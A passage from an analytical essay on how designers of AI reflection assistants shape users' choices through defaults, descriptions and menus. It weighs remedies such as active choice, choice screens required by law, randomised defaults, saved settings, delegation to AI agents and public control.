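Sobel answers that the point of idealising is to give people an accurate sense of what each option would be like. He compares it to testing which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her clean her palate between flavours and vary the order, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. They can do this without believing that some flavour is the correct favourite regardless of her tastes. Sobel also finds it implausible that philosophers chose full information to get the answers they wanted, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want. Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

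Sobel's reply gives a designer a reason to favour procedures that show users what their options involve. Before the woman decides about her parents, for example, she should know what life in a care home is like. The reply is less helpful for choosing between a dialogue and a panel that are equally accurate. The ice-cream test also assumes that tasting vanilla won't permanently change how much someone likes chocolate. Reflection might change what the woman likes, and she may have no way to undo that change before she tries the next procedure.

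### Reading preferences from choices

Some economists try to avoid appealing to idealised selves by relying only on what people choose. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, describe a proposal by Bernheim and Rangel (2009) to infer preferences only from consistent choices. If a user picks the dialogue over the briefing regardless of which is preselected, a designer can conclude that the dialogue is better for her. If she picks whichever one is preselected, the designer can't rank them.

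Goldin and Reck point out that researchers usually see each person choose only once, so they can't tell who is consistent. Their method estimates what consistent choosers want as a group. A consistent chooser is a person who picks the same option whichever option is the default. Applied to the reflection screen, the method needs four assumptions:

- Preselecting a procedure doesn't change which one a user prefers.
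- The default a user sees is unrelated to what she would choose, as it would be if the company assigned defaults at random.
- Consistent choosers pick what they prefer.
- Nobody avoids a procedure because it is preselected.

In the earlier invented example, 65% of users pick A when it is the default and 30% pick it when B is, which means that 30% always pick A, 35% always pick B and 35% are swayed. Among consistent choosers, the share who prefer A is:

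0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35) = 46%

A majority chose A under one default, and a majority chose B under the other. The method shows that consistent choosers favour B by 54% to 46%.

This result is useful, but it describes the people who need the default least. Consistent choosers get the procedure they want under either default, with at most one extra click. The default decides the procedure only for the swayed 35%, whose preferences Goldin and Reck describe as "entirely unrestricted" by these assumptions. The share of all users who prefer A could therefore be anywhere from 30%, if all the swayed users prefer B, to 65%, if they all prefer A.

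In Goldin and Reck's pension data, employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to want to enrol. Users who follow a default reflection procedure might also differ from other users, so a designer could be wrong to assume that both groups want the same things.

One partial solution is to compare similar people. Suppose half the users are experienced and half are new. Among experienced users, 55% pick A when it is the default and 45% pick it when B is the default. Among new users, the figures are 75% and 15%. The averages are still 65% and 30%, but 50% of experienced consistent choosers prefer A, compared with 37.5% of new ones. Six out of seven swayed users are new. If swayed users want what consistent choosers with the same experience want, about 39% of them prefer A, which is a better argument for making B the default.

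But this assumes that newcomers who accept any default have the same preferences as newcomers who take the trouble to reject one. Goldin and Reck also suggest changing how easily people are swayed by the default, for instance by making some memorise a ten-digit number, and seeing whose choices change. This works only if the distraction doesn't change people's preferences. That is doubtful for a choice about how to think, because a distracted user may really be better off with a short briefing.

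The four assumptions could fail too. A tired user might pick the shorter procedure under both defaults and regret it both times, so a consistent choice can still be a mistake. If 10% of users avoided whatever was preselected, the share of consistent choosers who prefer A would be 44%. If the designer didn't know how many users did this, the share of all users who prefer A could be anywhere from 0% to 95%.

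### Whether there is a preference to find

Goldin and Reck's model assumes that everyone has a preferred option, including people whose choices never reveal one. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise "preference purification", in which economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. This approach implicitly assumes that inside each person is a rational agent with stable preferences, trapped behind a layer of psychology that distorts what it wants. In his reply to Sunstein, Sugden calls the idea of such a hidden preference "psychologically ungrounded".

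Sunstein thinks it is often reasonable to say that people have preferences that bias or ignorance stops them from acting on. This seems right for his example of Edna, a professor who had long meant to join her university's pension plan but never got around to it. It is harder to apply to his example of Gretchen, who likes high-calorie lunches and knows what is in them. When her employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria, she starts choosing salad and likes it just as much. She makes no mistake in either case, so correcting for bias or ignorance wouldn't reveal which lunch she prefers.

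In *The Econ within or the Econ above*, Beck (2023) defends purification without an inner agent, basing it on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. A designer using this approach could ask which choice of procedure would make the user's attitudes coherent. That could rule out some choices, such as the harshest style of questioning for a user who says that nobody should ever pressure her about her faith. But often several choices would fit equally well. Both the dialogue and the briefing fit the values of the earlier user who weighs independence two to three times as heavily as being well informed.

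If a swayed user has no preference between the dialogue and the briefing, the designer can't be wrong about which she prefers. But the two may lead her to different values, so the designer still needs a reason for making one the default.

### Four rules for choosing a default

A designer could stop trying to find out what users really want and use a simpler rule. Four possibilities are to preselect the procedure that is easiest to leave, the one that changes users' current values least, the one that keeps most later options open, or the one that most people choose when there is no default. Here are some invented results for the four procedures:

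| Procedure | Minutes before a user can usefully stop | Average change in values (0–10) | Users who later try another procedure | Users who pick it with no default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, dialogue | 25 | 1.2 | 30% | 38% |
| B, briefing | 5 | 0.8 | 25% | 30% |
| C, panel | 40 | 1.5 | 45% | 12% |
| D, coach | 15 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% |

Suppose the briefing is the easiest to leave, the coach changes values least, the panel does most to keep options open, and the dialogue is the most popular. Each standard then favors a different default. The standards might agree more often in real results, but a company that could choose its standard after seeing those results would have a respectable argument for almost any default.

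Making the default whichever procedure is easiest to leave assumes that getting stuck in a bad procedure is worse than giving up on a good one too early. Many people would agree, but someone who thinks reflection only starts to work when it becomes uncomfortable would not. The rule protects users less than it seems to, because the people who accept a default without thinking may be the least likely to leave it. A procedure could also remove the wish to leave by changing what a user cares about, so the chance to stop has to come early.

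The rule of least change treats a user's current values as the standard, much like Carlsmith's appeal to actual attitudes. It suits someone who fears manipulation more than being wrong. But an assistant that agreed with everything the user said would satisfy this rule perfectly, and under it Huckleberry Finn would have kept his belief that helping Jim was wrong. The designer would also need to distinguish changes in values from changes in plans. If a user gives more to charity because she learns that malaria nets are cheaper than she thought, her values may not have changed.

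A designer who picks the default that keeps the most options open assumes that being able to change one's mind matters more than settling on an answer. Gloor's warning about people who never reach an endpoint applies here, and a user who wants to commit to a religious life may want fewer options. Options are also hard to count. A user who leaves the coach convinced that only discipline matters can still open the other three procedures, but she may never want to. The share of users who later try another procedure is a better measure than the number of procedures available, but it also rises when people dislike the one they got.

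Following active choosers is the rule closest to Sunstein's own suggestion. It assumes that people who choose are a good guide for people who would rather not, and that the largest group should decide for the rest, even though 62% of users in the table would have picked something other than the dialogue. Active choosers may also be wrong about what will help them. Sunstein notes in the Storrs lectures that people often mispredict how activities will affect their well-being, and someone who picks an untried procedure is making that kind of prediction. People who had tried all four would know more, but the procedures might have partly shaped their preferences.

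For a first session, ease of leaving seems the most defensible of the four standards. If the briefing turns out to be a bad choice, a user who stops after five minutes has lost little, and the designer doesn't have to claim that the user's current values are right or that other users know what suits her. This advantage would disappear if the briefing opened with its most upsetting figures, since those five minutes might then change her more than an hour of dialogue. For returning users, the choices of experienced users become a better guide, especially if people who started with different procedures end up choosing the same one.

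## What reduces the designer's hold, and what remains

A company with a good reason for its default still decides the procedure for everyone who presses "continue", and it writes the descriptions and the list of options. It could give up some of that control, or a regulator or the users could take some of it away. Most possible measures weaken one of the three levers (the default, the framing or the menu) and barely affect the other two.

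### Making users choose

Active choice removes the default by requiring users to pick something before they can continue. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a US company that required new employees to say within a month whether they wanted to join its pension plan. Far more new employees joined early under this system than under the company's later one, which left people out unless they signed up. Many who stayed out under the later system had probably just put off the decision.

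Carroll and colleagues also modelled when a company should require a choice. They found that requiring one is better when people want different things and tend to procrastinate, and that a default is better when people know too little to choose well. A reflection tool seems to meet both conditions, because its users probably need different procedures but can't tell on their first visit which one they need. If the tool requires a choice, the user's guess replaces the designer's, but she bases it on a description the designer wrote.

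Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested active choice on search engines, which also shape what people read. They recruited 2,354 desktop computer users, 96% of whom did most of their searches on Google, and recorded their searches with a browser extension. They asked one randomly chosen group which search engine they wanted as their default, then guided them through setting it. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group moved to Bing, while 14% of the Bing users moved to Google.

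Most Google users already believed they preferred Google, so asking them to choose changed almost nothing. First-time users of a reflection tool have no such favourite, so active choice would probably change more of their picks. In the invented example with two procedures, 35% of users followed whichever default they got. Without a default, they would have to rely on something else on the screen, such as a reassuring name, the top position or the fact that three of the five options are dialogues. Some of the default's influence would therefore pass to the framing and the menu.

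Active choice also makes people choose when they would rather not. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015), Sunstein suggests asking people whether they want to choose, and giving a default to those who don't. This respects their wishes, but it restores the default for the people whom defaults influence most.

### Choice screens required by law

The closest large-scale test of a menu for such tools comes from the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital platforms. Under certain conditions, it requires phones to show a screen where users pick a browser or search engine. In *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) estimated how many people would have used the browser Firefox without the law. Starting 15 months after the requirement began, usage was 113% higher than that estimate on iPhones and iPads, and 12% higher on Android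 devices.

The difference fits how the companies introduced the screens. Android showed them mainly on new devices, while Apple also showed them on devices people already owned. If an assistant offered active choice only to new users, existing users would likewise keep their current default.

A 113% increase is compatible with the finding that 1.2% of Google users moved to Bing. If one person in a hundred used a browser, a 113% increase would raise that to about two in a hundred. Allcott and colleagues also cite research that found only small effects from the EU's search-engine screen. Some of the evidence comes from people with an interest in the result. Two of the researchers on the browser study, Kush Amlani and Gemma Petrie, worked at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, when they co-wrote *Can browser choice screens be effective?* (2023), an experiment that Mozilla commissioned.

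Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* reports that somebody picks Firefox on one of these screens every ten seconds. Radic (2026), in *If at First Consumers Don't Switch, Regulate Again*, complains that people who treat such figures as proof the law works respect consumers' choices only "right up until they choose the wrong thing". He contrasts Firefox with Meta's paid, ad-free subscription, which fewer than 1% of users chose. He has a point about how to judge a menu. If 90% of users still picked the dialogue after a company stopped preselecting it, the menu might be working well, because the dialogue might suit them.

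Requiring a screen also leaves open what goes on it. CERRE (2023), a think tank on regulation in Europe, lists what the screen's designer can still vary, including the number and order of the options, the wording, the colours, what users see beforehand, and how often the choice appears. A law can set some of these. It can also bring in options from outside the company, which voluntary active choice doesn't do. A browser screen offers rival companies' products, while the reflection screen offers only procedures that one company built. A similar law could require the company to list a procedure from a university, a church or a competitor. Somebody would still have to decide who qualified, but it wouldn't have to be the company.

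### Leaving the default to chance

If some users ask the company to choose for them, it could pick each user's default at random. This removes any overall push towards one procedure, but each user is still influenced by the default they get. Shuffling the order of the options does the same for the effect of position. Neither method changes how the options are worded or which ones are listed. If a company listed three dialogues, a briefing and a panel, and preselected one of the five at random, about 60% of users would still get a dialogue as their default.

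Random defaults also let people measure what the procedures do. Comparing the values of people who chose the dialogue with those of people who chose the briefing would be misleading, because the two groups may have differed from the start. But if chance decides which default each user sees, the two groups should be alike apart from the default. In the invented example, the share of users who put family first was 59.5% when A was the default and 49% when B was, while the share who picked A was 65% and 30%. Dividing one difference by the other gives:

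(59.5 − 49) / (65 − 30) = 0.30

So the share of swayed users who put family first is 30 percentage points higher with A than with B. The calculation assumes that nobody avoids an option because it is preselected, and that the default affects users' values only by changing which procedure they use. The second assumption could fail if people who had to reject a default engaged more with the procedure they picked instead.

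The margin of error on the 30 points would be about 12 points either way with 1,000 users for each default, and about 4 with 10,000. A popular assistant could reach that many users in a day, but it would have to ask them about their values some months later. Outsiders could check the result only if the company published which default each user had seen, in a form that protected users' privacy.

Randomising would become hard to defend once there was good evidence that one of the procedures left users worse off.

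### Telling users about the default

A company could keep its default but tell users that it has one and why. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, tested this with hypothetical advance directives. They preselected either comfort or longer life for people online. They told some people about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The default still influenced what people chose. Similarly, nearly all the patients in the first advance-directive trial kept their choices after a researcher explained the default by phone.

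The result suggests that a designer who wants to be honest can disclose a default without making it ineffective, but also that a notice won't protect users. A user who learns that the company preselected the briefing has a reason to look at the other three procedures, but she still knows no more about them.

A more useful notice would give the reason for the default. "We start with the briefing because you can stop after five minutes" is a claim that users can test and critics can dispute. The notice could also describe a procedure's assumptions. Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, suggests that some of an adviser's built-in commitments may need disclosing to prevent unintended nudges. He says a company could advertise his own proposal as "Callardian", after the philosopher Agnes Callard, if it explained the label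 in terms non-specialists could follow.

Users would learn less from such a label than from the name of the Catholic chatbot Father Justin. Most people know roughly what a priest would tell them about caring for their parents, but very few could guess what a follower of Callard would say. The company also decides what the notice includes. Piumsomboon (2026) makes transparency one of the three principles of *Self++*, his design framework for AI in virtual and augmented reality, but concedes that choosing what to reveal is also a value judgement. He argues that users can at least inspect and revise such choices if the designer hasn't hidden them in the code.

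Disclosing the defaults may help people who never use the product more than those who do. Users spend a few seconds on a notice, but a journalist or researcher could spend weeks studying a public record of every default the company has used and why it changed each one. Such a record would make the designer's control easier to criticise but would not reduce it.

### Trying a procedure and choosing again

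Active choice did little in the search experiment because people had mistaken beliefs about the alternative. Allcott and colleagues offered another group money to use a different search engine for two weeks, then asked them to choose again without payment. For $10, 58% of Google users switched to Bing, and 33% of those who switched chose to stay with it. So about 19% of Google users who got this offer ended up choosing Bing, compared with about 1% of those who had to choose without trying it.

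Trying Bing raised people's ratings of its quality by 0.6 standard deviations. Among those who decided to keep it, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. Bing users who tried Google barely changed their minds, probably because they already knew Google.

The researchers offered a third group $10 to change their default for just two days, and nobody reminded them to change it back. Of the Google users in this group, 81% accepted. Among these people, Bing's share was 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. Of those still using Bing, 38% said they had stayed because they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered.

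Allcott and colleagues estimate from these results that 34% of users persistently ignore their search setting, and that the effort of switching hardly matters. They suggest a delayed choice screen, where every browser starts with Bing and asks users to choose after they have used it for a while. In their simulation, this reduced Google's share by 15 percentage points and left consumers about as well off overall. A choice screen at installation raised Bing's share by only 1.3 points.

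The participants were richer and better educated than the average US adult, and the experiment covered only desktop computers. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had done litigation consulting for Google. Still, participants were randomly assigned to choose with or without experience, and the difference between the two groups was very large.

A company could use the same design for reflection, letting users try each procedure briefly before they choose. Users would then depend less on the names and descriptions, so trials weaken the framing as well as the default. Someone who has tried Bing for two weeks still wants pages that answer her questions, so she chooses again with the same goal and more information. Two weeks of dialogues about her duties, however, may change what a user wants from reflection, and she would then judge the dialogues by values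 they helped to form.

Suppose 100 users would have picked the briefing at the start, but the company's default put them in the dialogue. Six months later, all of them still use it. Perhaps 40 have never thought about switching, 35 have found that it helps with questions they already cared about, and 25 prefer it because it has changed what they care about. A screen that asks users to choose again will help the first 40. The other 60 will say they prefer the dialogue, and the company can't tell the 35 from the 25 by asking them.

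Switching therefore gets harder even if it takes no more clicks. Suppose the woman has learned from the dialogue to distrust decisions based on statistics. The briefing is still on the menu, but she now sees it as a worse way to think. The longer she stays with the dialogue, the less the menu can offset the default that put her there.

Letting the user choose again early would help, ideally after the first session and a few days' break, when any temporary effect of the conversation has had time to fade. The assistant could also ask her at the start what would make her want to stop. She might write, "If I've stopped ringing my mother, ask me whether I still want to do this." The assistant could show her this note when it invites her to choose again. She could still decide that her old worry was mistaken, but she would have to think about it first. The note works only for changes she can imagine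 in advance, and it gives extra weight to her earlier values, which wouldn't suit someone who came to the tool to get away from them.

The second choice also needs to be active. If the screen preselects her current procedure, she keeps the original default just by pressing "continue", and the company can then claim that she has chosen it twice.

### Letting users keep their setting

Asking users to choose again can become a way to wear them down. The Dutch digital-rights organisation Bits of Freedom sued Meta over a version of this problem. Facebook and Instagram let users switch from a profiled feed, based on data about them, to one without profiling, but the apps returned to the profiled feed whenever the user reopened them or moved to another section.

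On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to keep each user's choice until the user changed it, and to make the setting easy to find. The court relied on the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. Fabbri (2026) explains in *Ineffective by design* that the judges didn't accept that moving around the app meant a user had decided to go back to profiling. They found that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy.

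The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld these orders on 10 March and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million. In that appeal, Meta had by then stopped contesting the finding that it had broken the law, though it said it still disagreed and would argue the point in separate proceedings. It has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. On 26 August 2026, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that Meta now appeared to comply with all the orders, though the two sides were still discussing whether it had done so on time. The orders cover only users in the Netherlands.

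The ruling stops Meta from reimposing the profiled feed on Dutch users who have rejected it, but those who do nothing still get that feed by default. A similar rule for reflection tools would protect a user who had chosen the briefing from being returned to the dialogue every Monday. The rule could still let the tool invite her to choose again twice a year, since an invitation that keeps her setting unless she changes it seems very different from a reset every time she opens the app.

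The case also shows how much a company can still decide after it has agreed to respect a setting. Bits of Freedom argued that a small "v" beside the words "For You" didn't make clear enough that Instagram users could switch feeds. The appeal judges disagreed, because people generally recognise the symbol as a drop-down menu. The organisation had also complained that the interface for the feed without profiling lacked essential functions. The judges didn't decide this point, because Bits of Freedom hadn't attached a claim to it. A company could likewise remember that a user prefers the briefing and then run the briefing on a weaker model.

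Checking compliance took months, even though anybody with a phone could see the setting. Meta introduced the changes in stages, and about 4% of users couldn't see them until at least mid-March. It also showed different groups different versions of the same screen to find out which worked best. When Bits of Freedom came across an unexpected screen, it couldn't tell whether this was a test, a bug or a failure to obey the court. Random assignment helps outsiders only if the company tells them about it.

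Fabbri ends by asking whether users will use the control they have won. The European Commission doesn't seem to know either. In August 2025 it invited bids for research on topics including how often people use such settings. If hardly anyone changes the feed, the ruling will still have protected the few who do, but the default will still determine what everyone else sees.

### Letting an AI agent choose

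A user could have her own AI agent read the menu and pick a procedure for her. An agent doesn't get tired and could read a long description of each option in a second, so it might seem immune to defaults.

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. They built an online grocery with two products in each of six categories, such as milk and pasta. They had 3,600 agents, running on six language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, use the website as a person would. They asked each agent to select its preferred product in every category for a meal with friends. Some agents saw a plain page, some saw one product in each category already selected, and others saw one product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers randomised the products' positions and gave each product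 the nudge half the time, so if the nudges had no effect, the agents would have picked the nudged product in about 50% of cases.

When the researchers switched the models' step-by-step reasoning from off to high, the share of agents' choices that kept the preselected product fell from about 92% to 86%. The share that went to the product with the customer satisfaction label rose slightly, from 96% to 98%.

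The averages hide large differences between models. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 48% of defaults, down from 84%, so the default no longer had any visible effect on it. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini followed the satisfaction label 99% of the time with reasoning, up from 91%. Halimeh and colleagues had not predicted these patterns across large and small models and regard them as tentative.

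If agents keep a default 92% of the time, whichever of two products it is, switching the default changes a product's share from 8% to 92%, a difference of 84 points. With high reasoning, the difference is 72 points. The earlier estimate for people choosing a reflection procedure, based mainly on the larger advance-directive trial, was about 25 points. If two procedures differed by 30 points in the share of people they led to put family first, switching the default would change that share by 7.5 points (0.25 × 30) when people chose for themselves. It would change the share by about 25 points (0.84 × 30) if agents chose everyone's procedure and followed the default as strongly as they did in the shop without reasoning.

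That is probably too pessimistic. The agents knew nothing about what the user liked, and the two products in each category were close substitutes, so they had little reason to reject the one already in the basket. Following the satisfaction label may even have been sensible, since it was the only evidence of quality from other customers. An agent with years of its user's messages would have more information for choosing between a dialogue and a briefing. The experiment would be easy to repeat with agents that had a description of their user, and the result would be much more relevant to this choice.

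An agent could also rewrite every description in the same plain style, read the options in several orders, and ask for a procedure that wasn't on the list, which few users would bother to do. Halimeh and colleagues propose that websites mark defaults and popularity badges in a form software can read, so that agents can discount them. They also suggest that developers publish scores for how easily such cues sway each model's choices. Both proposals depend on cooperation from the people who design the menus and the models.

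The user would still depend on whoever built the agent. Koralus describes a dilemma in which people either face decisions too complex for them to handle or let choice architecture that others control compromise their autonomy. Delegating the choice of procedure spares the woman the complexity but leaves others in control of the choice architecture. If the same company makes her agent and her reflection tool, it designs both the menu and the agent that chooses from it. If another company makes the agent, two designers can influence her, though their leanings may not match. An agent that doesn't know her well enough has to ask what she cares about before it can choose, and its questions already start the reflection in its own way.

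### Shared control over menus and defaults

The remaining option is for someone other than the company to set the menu and the default. A regulator has no subscriptions to sell, so it has less reason to favour a procedure that keeps people talking. But it would need to know which default is better, and its mistakes would affect everybody at once. Allcott and colleagues simulated making Bing the default in every browser. Bing's market share rose by 39 percentage points, but consumers lost the equivalent of $73 each per year, because many ended up with a search engine they strongly disliked. A regulator that chose one default for all reflection tools would have no such dollar estimate of the harm. It would also remove the variety between companies that lets their leanings cancel out.

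The philosopher Matthieu Queloz (2025) demands, among other things, that the public be able to contest the norms by which AI advisers operate. For a reflection tool, these norms would include the rule for choosing the default and the test the coach applies before it accepts that a user has changed her mind. This demand stops short of public control of the default. *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, where Queloz makes it, responds to Lang's proposal for an adviser that learns a user's values by reasoning with her. Queloz worries that whoever controls such advisers could use them to manipulate people who have much less power. He draws on the "liberalism of fear", Judith Shklar's view that a liberal society should put preventing the worst abuses of power ahead of achieving the greatest good.

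Lang replies that an adviser built to his design would rule out interference by third parties. Once the company has paired it with a user, it would have a "single intake valve", taking in information only from her. A company or government could then influence her only through the commitments the adviser needs to work at all, such as some view of logic, of what counts as evidence and of how values change. Lang treats how to make companies follow the design as a separate matter, and he admits that it would be tricky to verify that a supposedly personal adviser wasn't secretly serving somebody else's values.

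He is right that poor implementation is no objection to a good design. But most of the practical difficulty lies in implementation, which his design doesn't address. EU law already entitled people to a feed without profiling, and it still took a lawsuit, two judgments and months of testing to make one company save one setting. An adviser's conversations would be far harder to inspect than a feed. The commitments that Lang allows also matter a great deal for reflection, because whether the woman's new view of her parents counts as growth or as an excuse depends on the theory of how values change.

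The two also disagree about the adviser's ability to remember more than the user. Queloz imagines a user who denies holding a value, and an adviser that replies by citing 132 earlier occasions on which she felt differently. Even if the adviser is wrong, she will struggle to resist. Lang answers that strong evidence ought to be hard to resist. If 30 of her closest friends and relatives told her the same thing, or if she found the same pattern in her own diaries, she would be right to take it seriously. However, the friends and relatives would have seen her in different places and formed their own opinions. The adviser's 132 occasions may all come from conversations in which it chose the questions, so the same bias could affect all of them.

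Queloz's last worry is that personal advice turns political problems into private ones. The woman's dilemma exists partly because care homes are expensive, and an assistant that helps her divide her income may never raise the question of who ought to pay for them. Lang says whether this happens depends on the user's own values, and that an adviser which pushed political views on her would no longer be personalised. He accepts that avoiding domination should come before helping people fulfil their aspirations. He also supports public contestability, but has reservations about how much democratic control Queloz has in mind.

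Users could also choose the default together, for example through an elected panel or a vote. This would remove the company's commercial motive from the choice and give people some say over a system that influences them. But if the dialogue had been the default for two years, most voters would know only the dialogue, and some would have come to value what it encourages. The vote could then confirm the company's original choice. Assigning defaults at random for a period before the vote would give voters more varied experience and provide evidence about what each procedure does.

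If an outside body or a vote sets only the default, the company can still reword the descriptions, so whoever takes over one lever would need some authority over the others. The table shows how each measure would probably affect all three.

| Measure | Default | Framing | Menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Gone, except for users who ask not to choose | Remains, and probably matters more | Remains, and probably matters more |
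| Random default and order | Still influences individuals, but favours no listed option overall | Order evens out; wording remains | Remains; splitting an option still raises its share |
| Disclosure | Still works, but is easier to criticise | Easier to criticise if the company publishes each version | Remains, unless the company lists what it left out |
| Trial followed by active choice | Much weaker, unless the trial itself changes users' values | Weaker, because users have first-hand experience | Remains |
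| Scheduled re-choice | Weaker for users who forgot to switch, but not for those whose values moved | Remains | Remains |
| Saved settings | Applies at first, but can't return once a user rejects it | Remains | Remains |
| Choice screen required by law | Gone | Partly passes to the regulator | Partly passes to the regulator |
| User's own AI agent | May be stronger than it is for people | Popularity labels may be stronger; other wording is untested | Weaker if the agent asks for unlisted procedures |
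| Outside or collective control | Passes to the new body | Remains, unless the body also approves the wording | Passes to the new body if it controls the list |
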